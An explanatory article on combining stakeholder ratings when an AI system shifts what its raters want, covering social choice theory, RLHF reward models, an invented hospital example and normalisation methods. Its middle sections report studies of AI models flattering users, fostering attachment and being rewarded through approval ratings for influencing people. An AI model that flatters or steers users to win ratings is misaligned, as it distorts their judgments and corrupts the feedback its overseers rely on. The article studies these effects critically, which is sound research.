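# Combining stakeholder ratings when the AI being rated changes what people want

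## The feedback loop and the terms needed to describe it

Organisations that build or run AI systems often improve them by asking people to rate what the systems produce. When several groups with different interests give ratings, the organisation has to put the ratings on a common scale, combine them into one score and adjust the system to raise that score. Most methods for combining ratings come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can reach a decision from its members' preferences. The theory usually treats those preferences as fixed in advance, but people who work with an AI system every day may come to want different things because of it. Their later ratings then partly reflect the system's earlier effect on them, and a rising score can mean that the system has improved, that the raters have changed, or both. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned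 with making AI systems act on human intentions and values, have not settled how to combine ratings when this happens.

### The loop

A *stakeholder* is a person or group whom the system affects and whose ratings its operators collect. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for all affected actors, including the general public, and not only parties with money at stake. Operators can rarely ask everyone, so *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from the whole stakeholder population and treats the people who give ratings as a sample that should represent it.

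One turn of the loop runs as follows.

1. The system produces outputs. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do in each situation; for a language model, that means the probability of each possible response to each possible prompt.
2. Stakeholders rate the outputs, say from 0 to 10.
3. The operators apply a *normalisation*, a formula that turns each raw rating into a *satisfaction score* on a scale that all the stakeholders share.
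4. They combine the scores with an *aggregation rule*, a formula or voting method that yields one decision, and adjust the policy towards whatever the rule favours.
5. Stakeholders live with the new outputs, and some of them come to want something else. Their next ratings carry the change back into step 2.

The choice of rule in step 4 matters even when nobody's wishes change. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three rules pick different winners from the same 23 ballots ranking options A, B and C. The Borda count, which awards points by rank, picks C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, picks A. Ranked pairs, which in this case discards the narrowest of three head-to-head majorities that form a cycle, picks B.

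Step 5 needs some further vocabulary. A *preference profile* is the list of all stakeholders' preferences at one moment. Write *P*ₜ for the profile in round *t* and *π*ₜ for the policy then in use. The step comes to

*P*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*P*ₜ, *π*ₜ).

With fixed preferences, *f* returns *P*ₜ. Preferences can also change for reasons unconnected with the system. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift, generational change and abrupt shifts in the environment. These change the profile in the same way under every policy. *Preference endogeneity* means that what stakeholders want depends partly on the system's policy.

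*Influence* is the difference between the preferences people hold with the system and those they would have held without it. The term does not imply that the difference is good or bad. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from outright manipulation. They also describe preferences and behaviour as affecting each other, since people act on what they like and come to like some of what they do. A system that steers behaviour can therefore change preferences even if nobody designed it to.

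### An invented hospital

In this invented example, a hospital has an AI assistant that writes discharge notes, the documents patients take home, in style A, B or C. Patients, nurses and administrators each rate the three styles from 0 to 10. The assistant then writes in style A for one period, and the groups rate the styles again.

| | A, before | B, before | C, before | A, after | B, after | C, after |
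|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Nurses | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Administrators | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

At the start, only the patients like style A. Nurses and administrators both rank it last and C first. Using A for a period reverses both of their rankings but leaves the patients' ratings unchanged. If the hospital had used B or C for that period instead, all nine ratings would have stayed the same. Everyone answers honestly both times.

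After one period of A, everyone ranks A first. Unanimity normally ends an argument about what a group should do. Overriding it would break one of the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow set for any acceptable method of combining preferences, as Conitzer and colleagues recount. But this unanimity exists only because the hospital ran style A, which two of the three groups had ranked last, and a period of B or C would not have produced it. The figures fit equally well whether the nurses discovered that style A saves them telephone calls from confused patients or merely got used to it, so it remains an open question whether A has become the right choice.

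### Influence and deliberate misreporting

Raters can also distort a combined score by giving ratings they do not believe. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest report produces an average of 5. If the evaluator reports 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to 3. The median, the middle rating of the three, stays at 6 either way. With the median, a rater whose only aim is to bring the result closer to their own true rating can never gain by lying, a property called strategy-proofness. This property is hard to achieve in general. Conitzer and colleagues summarize a result from the 1970s by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite as showing that every reasonable voting rule will sometimes reward an insincere vote.

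Misreporting changes a rater's report but not their preferences, while influence changes the preferences, which the rater still reports honestly. Social choice theorists have spent decades developing defences against false reports, but those defences do not protect against influence. In the hospital, the median rating of style A rises from 3 before the period (from ratings of 9, 2 and 3) to 9 afterwards (from 9, 9 and 8). The median is a strategy-proof rule, but it does not filter out any of this change, and an auditor who checked every nurse for sincerity would find nothing wrong.

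A nurse who raises her rating of style A from 2 to 9 only because a manager favours it leaves the same record as a nurse who has changed her mind, so an operator cannot tell the two apart from the ratings alone.

### Where RLHF fits

The best-known version of the loop is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce what a learned score of human judgments rates highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard procedure. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a function *r* that predicts how people would rate an output by giving each response a number. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response *y* to response *y′* is

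σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two responses with equal rewards split the annotators evenly; a lead of one point corresponds to about 73 per cent preferring the better one. Finally the developers adjust the policy *π* so as to maximise

expected *r* − (1/β) × KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀).

Here *π*₀ is the model before this training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new response probabilities have moved from the old ones. A larger β weakens the penalty, so the policy can move further from *π*₀ to increase reward.

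In terms of the five steps above, comparisons replace 0-to-10 ratings. The swap is not quite neutral because, as Franklin and colleagues point out, people judge the same thing differently when they compare it with alternatives than when they assess it alone. The reward model both normalises and aggregates, mostly without anyone having chosen a rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. When annotators want different things, fitting one reward function still settles the conflict. With unlimited comparisons and freedom to give every response its own reward, the fitted rewards rank the responses exactly as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, would. A response's Borda score in this setting is the probability that it wins against a randomly drawn rival.

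The last formula assumes that preferences are fixed. The policy *π* varies, but *r*, the function used to score the model, remains the one that the developers fitted beforehand, however the model comes to behave. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) similarly notes that in RLHF, developers reconcile competing preferences once, before they optimise the policy. Personalisation does not remove the assumption. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, an assistant that aims to satisfy a user's currently inferred preferences still has a fixed target, even if that target differs from one user to the next.

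How much this matters depends on who rates and for how long. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the assumption of static preferences but grants that it is reasonable when people use a system only briefly and apart from their wider social life. Much annotation meets those conditions. Developers have recruited raters through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and a contractor who compares two summaries of a news story has little exposure to the model and perhaps no further use for it. The loop closes when developers collect new feedback from people who have used the deployed system for some time, like the nurses in the hospital. A reward model fitted to those ratings depends on the policies deployed earlier, and the formula does not represent that dependence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll,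 Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal model of preferences that change under the system's actions to argue that training as if preferences were static can reward a system for influencing users in ways they may not want.

### How the subject formed

In 1950 Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, asked whether any procedure could lead from "a set of known individual tastes" to a consistent pattern of social decisions. He began with an old puzzle about majority voting. If three voters rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the group has no consistent ranking. Arrow showed that the problem extends beyond majority voting. In the modern statement that Conitzer and colleagues give, a single person must decide the group ranking under any rule that accepts every set of individual rankings, returns a consistent group ranking, respects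 unanimity, and ranks any two options only by how individuals rank those two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, the result set the agenda for contemporary social choice theory.

Arrow's framework allows people to have any tastes, and a change in tastes can change the group's ranking, but the decision cannot change people's tastes. Arrow deliberately excluded that possibility. In a passage of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) carried by the quotation site Quotewise, he set aside the "game aspects" of the problem, by which he meant misreporting, and then further assumed that the decision process cannot alter individual values. He called this the standard view in economics and named Thorstein Veblen, J. M. Clark and Frank Knight as writers who had found it unrealistic. He also recognized that if the method of choosing can change what people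 value, it becomes much harder to know what it means for one method to be better than another. Later theorists mostly kept his assumption. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) still describes preferences supplied from outside as the normal starting point of social choice theories.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites the economists Amartya Sen (1977) and Samuel Bowles (1998) for the view that people's choices reflect institutions, adaptation, identity and power as well as their welfare. Welfare economists still had a good reason to rely on choices, because doing so let them avoid judging how other people should live. That reason is much weaker when the system that measures people's preferences also helps produce them.

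Computer scientists have modelled repeated decisions with changing preferences as a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and moves the world, with some probability, to a new state. In *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (2013), David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia use preference profiles as the states, so a policy, like a voting rule, picks an option for every profile the group might hold. Kulkarni and Neth used the same kind of model in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020), with automated decision systems in mind, and worked out which reward functions agree with utilitarianism, the principle of maximising total welfare.

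Alignment researchers took up the question later, from two directions. Conitzer and colleagues mainly studied disagreement between people, while Carroll and colleagues studied conflict between one person's earlier and later preferences. Carroll and colleagues noted that the two problems are similar, but that theirs has an added difficulty because the system can influence the person whose preferences it serves. The hospital has both problems. More recent proposals focus more directly on the change itself. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that alignment research treats preferences as targets external to the system. They propose that designers regulate how a system affects people's preferences over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* considers a population rather than a single user, where the outcome also depends on how much people differ and who is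 connected to whom.

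## How a system's outputs change what its raters want

In the invented hospital, the nurses' rating of style A rose from 2 to 9 after a period with it. At least seven processes can produce a rise like this: new information, persuasion, flattery, habit, attachment, lowered expectations, and a change in which nurses still answer. Some of these change what the nurses believe the style does, and others change what they care about. A change in who answers can raise the rating even if no nurse changes her mind.

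### Beliefs, preferences and samples

Beliefs describe what the world is like. Preferences, as Franklin and colleagues define them, concern what it ought to be like. A rating mixes the two. Suppose a nurse cares about one thing only, whether a discharge note leads to a telephone call from a confused patient. Let *b* be the share of style A notes that she expects to cause no call. Let *v*₁ be the value, out of 10, that she puts on a note without a call, and *v*₀ the value she puts on a note with one. Her rating is

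*r* = *b* × *v*₁ + (1 − *b*) × *v*₀.

At the start she expects one note in five to cause no call, and she values no call at 10 and a call at 0, so *r* = 2. If a month of experience teaches her that nine notes in ten cause no call, *r* rises to 9, although her values haven't changed. But *r* also rises to 9 if she still expects calls after four notes in five and has stopped minding them much (*v*₀ = 8.75).

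Both cases change her preference between the styles, so both count as influence, but they differ in what an operator could check. Kanwal and Tran distinguish preferences for actions from preferences for the goals those actions serve, and report that people often keep a goal while switching the means. A nurse who has learned about the calls has switched means, and the hospital can check her new belief against the telephone log, but it can't use any log to check whether a nurse who stopped minding the calls was right to do so.

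| Channel | What it changes | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| New information | A belief about what an option leads to | Nurses find that style A causes fewer calls |
| Persuasion | A belief, a preference or both | The assistant adds arguments for style A |
| Flattery | A belief about oneself, and trust in the flatterer | The assistant praises every nurse's edits |
| Habit | How pleasant or easy an option is | Nurses learn to skim style A quickly |
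| Attachment | A preference for continuing with this system | Nurses would miss the assistant |
| Lowered expectations | The standard that a rater applies | Administrators forget how complete the old notes were |
| Change in who rates | Only the sample | Nurses who dislike style A stop answering |

### Persuasion and the Habermas Machine

Persuasion is the hardest channel to classify, because a speaker can supply facts or can press a listener to weigh the same facts differently. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An assistant might leave this person falsely believing that the forest is degraded scrubland. Or it might pressure a person who knows the facts into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection.

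An experiment on political discussion shows how hard it can be to tell what kind of change has taken place. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a language model that mediates between people who disagree. Small groups in the United Kingdom used it to discuss divisive issues such as Brexit and immigration. Each participant wrote down an opinion, and the model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse. The participants then criticised the drafts, and the model revised them.

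The training followed the same loop as the hospital's. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned the model and fitted a reward model to human judgments over successive rounds of data collection, aiming to maximise the group's approval ratings. The study's abstract reports that the 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants also often changed their views afterwards and converged on a shared position. Groups became less divided after AI mediation, but not when members simply shared their opinions.

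The last comparison suggests that the mediated procedure changed people's views more than just telling them what others thought did, so it was influence in the neutral sense of the word. Whether it was also deliberation depends on how the change came about.

Several features of the procedure favour deliberation. Participants had to give their own opinions and then criticise a draft, both of which require thought. Franklin and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criterion that influence is manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The Habermas Machine seems to engage that capacity. Its statements also gave dissenting voices a prominent place, according to the article as quoted in *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), which counts against the idea that the minority simply gave in. Tessler said the model "was not trained to be persuasive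 but to act as a mediator", as quoted in *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the "Habermas machine"* (2024).

The remark describes the designers' aim, but the training signal was approval. A statement can win approval because it captures what the group already shares, because it is vague enough to offend nobody, or because reading it moves people towards it. Training on approval ratings rewards all three. The comparison with opinion-sharing also does not show which part of the procedure changed people's views, since the mediated groups read a machine-written text and also spent time criticising it. Giving some groups a human mediator's statement with the same content would help to separate the two, as would asking participants weeks later whether they still held the new view and why.

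Later commentary has mostly not disputed the numbers. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the findings as statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that relatively few empirical studies have tested how well language models perform deliberative tasks. On the present evidence, the process had the form of deliberation, and a text optimised for the participants' approval was one of the things that changed their views.

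### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI systems to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is in 11 language models. The models affirmed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

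Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum and read a reply that either defended or criticised their conduct. One of these also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants were told that a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with a version of GPT-4o. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version compared with the critical one, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

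| | Imagined conflict, varied style (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Flattery changed participants' belief that they were in the right, which is a judgment about themselves, and their willingness to apologise, which is closer to a preference. It also raised the quality rating, the measure an operator would collect, by roughly 9 to 15 per cent. In an exploratory analysis of the letters participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattery. That other person is also a stakeholder, but nobody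 asked them for a rating.

The experiments did not include a neutral version of the model. In the live chat described in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one model was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as the opposite. Part of each gap may therefore come from the second model's criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral version is hard to build because readers often took replies meant as neutral to be implicit approval. They also chose ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts for the live chat, partly because people's beliefs about such conflicts can change. The effects may be smaller where people are surer of themselves. Participants answered right after the exchange, so the results cannot show how long the effects last.

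When the reply was labelled as written by an AI, participants rated its quality lower than when it was labelled as written by a person, but the flattery shifted their judgment of the conflict just as much. People can therefore give a reply a low rating and still be influenced by it. Participants also often described the flattering models as objective, fair or honest, so the fact that users found the Habermas Machine unbiased is a weaker reason to trust it.

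Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for related patterns in ordinary use of the company's Claude assistant. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by their potential to disempower the user. The categories were conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, those in which the user handed value judgments to the assistant, and those in which the user handed over actions, such as deciding what to write to a partner. Potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe form, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and it usually arose through sycophantic validation. Milder cases were far more frequent in some areas. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind.

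Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had left feedback. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This correlation could arise without any change in what users want, because people who come for validation are pleased to get it. It is still a problem for anyone who trains on approval. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering response.

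Some of these users later changed their minds. Sharma and colleagues found people who sent messages the assistant had drafted, then returned to the conversation with regrets such as "it wasn't me". Regretted or misaligned actions appeared in only 0.018 per cent of conversations, but the researchers treat this figure as a lower bound because a person who regrets a message may never come back to say so. If a user gave a thumbs-up before regretting the message, that rating stays in the data.

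### Habit and attachment

People can come to prefer something because they have chosen it or grown used to it. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected one less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Franklin and colleagues add that people on average prefer activities that are easier for them. A nurse who has learned where to find the medication list in style A notes has a reason to like style A, but she would have had the same reason to like style B if she had spent a month reading style B notes instead.

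Repeated use can also make a system less appealing to people even as they grow more attached to it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, by adding different amounts of a pattern called a *steering vector* to its internal activations. They also randomised whether participants discussed personal and emotional topics or government policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

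After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagingness than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the lead was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen and ratings of the others had risen at nearly the same rate. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between the two at any stage, so the initial lead reflected charm and had little to do with usefulness.

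Measures of attachment moved the other way. Participants with relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. They also ended the month about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future, adjusting for how keen they were at the start. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of wanting from liking, a pattern known from addiction research. In their sample, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate one additional case of this kind for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. After a month of use, the relationship-seeking versions had produced no measurable gain in emotional or social health.

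The change in future demand is among the clearest evidence of preference change in this literature, because the researchers assigned the versions at random and measured the preference before and after. A single conversation had no detectable effect on future demand a month later. The growth in sadness is weaker evidence about relationship-seeking behaviour. Sadness rose in every group by about 2 points a week, mostly in the final week as participants faced losing daily access, and the extra growth under the warmer versions only just reached statistical significance. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions were also about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems are actually conscious.

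Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate warmth setting, and the warmest version put people off. By the researchers' own scoring of 100 models, the median model released in 2025 was already closer to that peak than to either extreme.

An operator who collected only post-conversation ratings in this trial would have seen the warm versions fare worse over time, even though they succeeded when measured by demand. An operator who asks for ratings after a single session is the most likely to choose a warm version, and Kirk and colleagues note that developers typically gather preferences for training this way.

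### Lowered expectations

People who keep using a mediocre system may stop expecting anything better, and so rate it higher. Kanwal and Tran mention economic models in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to what they expected. In a simple version, an administrator's rating is 5 plus the quality of the notes minus the quality she expected. If the quality is 4 and she expected 6, she rates the notes 3. If her expectation later falls to 1, she rates the same notes 8.

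Whether this lower standard is a change of preference depends on whether it applies to every discharge note. If it does, the administrator's ratings of all three styles rise together and keep the same order. That would be close to a scale shift, a change in how someone uses the rating scale without a change in what they prefer. The hospital's figures do not fit this explanation, because the administrators' rating of A rose from 3 to 8 while their ratings of B stayed at 4 and of C fell.

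Ratings for the relationship-avoiding models rose in Kirk and colleagues' trial, perhaps because people who had hoped for a lively companion lowered their expectations. They may equally have discovered that they liked a dry one, and the rise in ratings doesn't show which happened.

### Who still rates

Average ratings can also change because different people respond. Suppose the nurses' initial 2 for style A was an average over eight nurses, of whom seven gave it a 1 and one gave it a 9. If the seven get tired of complaining and ignore the next survey, the average rises to 9, even though no one's preferences or beliefs have changed. The system may still have caused the rise, because the seven stopped responding as a result of their experience with style A, so an operator cannot dismiss it as a sampling accident.

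In the conversations with user feedback that Sharma and colleagues studied, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The possible explanations they list include a change in who leaves feedback and growing trust in AI. They do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

Trials can keep the bias from dropouts small if most people stay. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 89 per cent of participants finished. If the 11 per cent who left would have given ratings 20 points lower than those who stayed, their absence would raise an average by about 2 points. If each group lost the same share of such people, the bias would cancel out when the groups were compared. An operator who relies on a voluntary feedback button cannot be sure the bias is small, because the operator does not know who chose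 not to press it.

### How much ratings move without any AI

All of these channels affect people whose answers were never perfectly steady. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured that unsteadiness in a setting where no AI tried to help, advise or please anyone. They showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which patient should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 of these choices. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their characteristics shuffled so that participants would not recognise the pairs.

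When people judged the same pair of patients repeatedly, they departed from their more frequent answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. They did so least often when nearly every characteristic favoured the same patient, and more often when the characteristics favoured different patients. If each answer departs from a person's usual choice with probability *q*, independently of the others, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). That is about 11 per cent for *q* = 0.06 and 32 per cent for *q* = 0.20. An operator who asked each rater once before a system's launch and once after it could therefore find about a third of them reversing a hard choice even if the system had not influenced them.

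Random reversals of this kind mostly cancel in the average of a large group, since about as many people move one way as the other, but drift does not. Keswani and colleagues also found signs of drift. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how closely the models agreed. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Among the 196 people who answered the repeated pairs most consistently, the fitted models relied on fewer patient characteristics over time, on average. These participants may have been tired and taken short cuts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. The researchers conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, cannot show why an individual's preferences changed.

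The figures also have a sampling problem, because they describe only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in three or more sessions. The sessions spanned at most about two weeks, and lay people judging imaginary patients may be less steady than professionals judging real ones. Asking the questions may itself have affected participants' preferences, since, according to Kanwal and Tran, eliciting a preference already intervenes in how it forms.

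Noise and influence may also be greatest on the same questions. Keswani and colleagues found that answers were least stable on the closest choices, and in the experiments that Kanwal and Tran review, choosing changed preferences most when those preferences started out weak. If a system's influence follows the same pattern, noise will make it hardest to detect on the questions where it is largest.

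### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

The change in an average rating between two surveys has several parts:

observed change = influence + drift + change in the sample + noise.

Drift here means the change that the same people would have undergone without the system. A before-and-after comparison measures the total change but not its parts. The nurses' rise of 7 points could reflect an influence of 7 with no drift, an influence of 2 and a drift of 5 (if a new head nurse has been praising notes of that sort), or an influence of 9 and a drift of −2. The invented example removes this ambiguity by stipulating that every rating would have stayed the same after a period of B or C, but a real hospital could not observe a period that did not happen. Larger samples reduce the noise but do not separate the other three parts.

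Kirk and colleagues' trial shows how much the simple comparison can mislead. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points from the first session to the twentieth. An analyst who looked only at those participants would report a small loss of appeal. But ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19 points per session, so the relationship-seeking models lost about 7 points relative to them, more than twice as much. Random assignment makes the larger figure credible as an effect of the model's manner, because whatever else happened to the participants that month happened to both groups.

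Even this comparison only measures the effect of one kind of AI against another, because everyone in the trial talked to a model every weekday. It cannot show how their preferences would have changed over four weeks without those conversations. A second trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer to that baseline: 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, and they describe comparisons between the trials as non-causal.

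## Turning ratings into comparable satisfaction scores

Even an operator who knew exactly how far each group's ratings had moved would still have to combine them, and a point may represent different amounts of satisfaction for different people. The simplest method is to add the raw ratings. Before the hospital's period of style A, the sums are 14 for A, 16 for B and 14 for C, so B wins. This treats an administrator's point as equal to a patient's, but the administrators used only the numbers from 3 to 5, while the patients used 1 to 9. The administrators' narrow range could mean that they care little about how discharge notes read, or that they care as much as the patients do but are cautious with numbers.

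Economists have the same problem with *utility*, a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an option. If a set of utilities *u* fits someone's choices, including choices between gambles, then so does *a* × *u* + *b* for any number *b* and any positive *a*. The constant *b* sets the zero point and doesn't change which option has the highest sum, because it adds the same amount to every option. The multiplier *a* sets the size of the unit and can change the winner. If one administrator's points count four times as much as anyone else's, the sums become 23 for A, 28 for B and 29 for C, and C wins.

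Every normalisation requires deciding how much each person's points are worth. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) distinguish three purposes it might serve. It may be meant to measure how strong people's preferences really are. It may set aside real differences in strength for fairness, so that one person with very strong preferences does not decide everything. Or it may provide a workable common scale where no true comparison exists. The purpose matters when the scores are used to measure satisfaction, because a scale built to give each group an equal voice may not show whether any group is better off.

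### Four formulas

In the table, *r*(*x*) is a person's raw rating of option *x*. The minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) all refer to that one person's ratings.

| Normalisation | Satisfaction score of *x* | What it makes equal between people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | (*r*(*x*) − min) / (max − min) | The gap between best and worst option | Two extreme ratings set the whole scale |
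| Division by standard deviation | (*r*(*x*) − mean) / standard deviation | The spread of the ratings | Someone who likes one option out of many gets a huge score for it |
| Ranks | Number of options ranked below *x* | The gap between neighbours in a ranking | Strength of preference disappears |
| Distance from a reference point | (*r*(*x*) − *r*(bad)) / (*r*(good) − *r*(bad)) | The gap between two chosen reference options | Someone has to choose the references |

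The last formula uses two reference points because the first fixes only the zero of each person's scale, and the second fixes the unit. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes a correction that fixes only the zero. In Community Notes, where users rate notes written to accompany social media posts, a statistical model estimates how generous each rater generally is, so that a lenient rater does not raise every note's score. This removes differences in *b* but not in *a*. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes 0-to-1 scaling with two reference points, setting a "good" option to one and a "bad" option to zero. Min-max scaling is the special case in which the references are each person's own best and worst options.

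To apply the last formula, suppose the hospital also asks everyone to rate a blank page and a note that a senior clinician had plenty of time to write. Patients and nurses rate the blank page 0 and the note 10, while administrators rate them 2 and 6. The totals for the three styles are as follows.

| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 14 | 16 | 14 | B |
| Min-max scaling | 1.00 | 1.79 | 2.00 | C |
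| Division by standard deviation | −1.45 | 0.47 | 0.98 | C |
| Ranks | 2 | 3 | 4 | C |
| Two reference notes | 1.35 | 1.70 | 1.65 | B |

Under min-max scaling, the patients' scores for A, B and C are 1, 0.63 and 0. The nurses' are 0, 0.67 and 1, and the administrators' are 0, 0.50 and 1. One raw point from an administrator changes the scaled score by a half, and one from a patient changes it by an eighth. This is the four-to-one ratio that made C win above. Using the reference notes reduces the administrators' advantage, because their answers suggest that going from 3 to 5 covers only half the distance between a useless note and an excellent one.

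### The case for 0-to-1 scaling

Relative utilitarianism scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and then adds them. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens showed that for preferences over lotteries (gambles among the options), this is the only rule that satisfies a certain weakened set of Arrow's conditions. Arrow required the group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. The main change is that Dhillon and Mertens drop the part of this requirement that makes the strength of people's preferences irrelevant. They argue that anyone who wants to compare strengths has to give up the full requirement, because the evidence that someone strongly prefers B to A comes from how that person compares both with other things.

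Gambles provide such a comparison. On this reading, a nurse's score of 0.67 for B means that she would be as content with B for certain as with a two-in-three chance of C, her favourite, and a one-in-three chance of A, her least favourite. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, measure strength of preference this way and give a short argument for equal weights. They start from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that, under his conditions, the group must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. They add the principle that if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, the group should be indifferent too. If switching between two options gives one person a gain of *d* and the other a loss of *d*, the weighted sum changes by *w*₁*d* − *w*₂*d*, which is zero only if the weights are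 equal.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that a full unit of one person's utility counts as much as a full unit of another's. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this is a moral judgment and that it treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they do not. The argument also requires ratings that reflect which gambles people would accept. The nurses' 0-to-10 form does not record this, so the hospital cannot assume that a four-point gap means twice as much to a nurse as a two-point gap.

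An older objection is that the choice of endpoints is arbitrary. As Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recount, Amartya Sen pointed out that it would be just as symmetric to give the worst option 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1, and Andrew Sepielli asked why we should equalise the minimum and maximum rather than the mean and maximum. Sen's scaling also picks C in the hospital example, but symmetry alone does not single out min-max scaling.

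### The case for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that some normalisations give people a more equal say than others. They write mainly about one person who is undecided between moral theories, but offer the same method for comparing people. They object to min-max scaling because it depends only on the endpoints.

Suppose two people rate ten styles of note. A blunt rater gives five of them 10 and the other five 0. A careful rater gives one style 10, one 0, four 5.5 and four 4.5. Both have a range of 10, so min-max scaling divides their ratings by the same number. Now take two styles that the careful rater scores 5.5 and 4.5 and the blunt rater scores 0 and 10. In a choice between these two, the blunt rater has ten times the careful rater's weight. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the range reduces the ratio to about four and a half.

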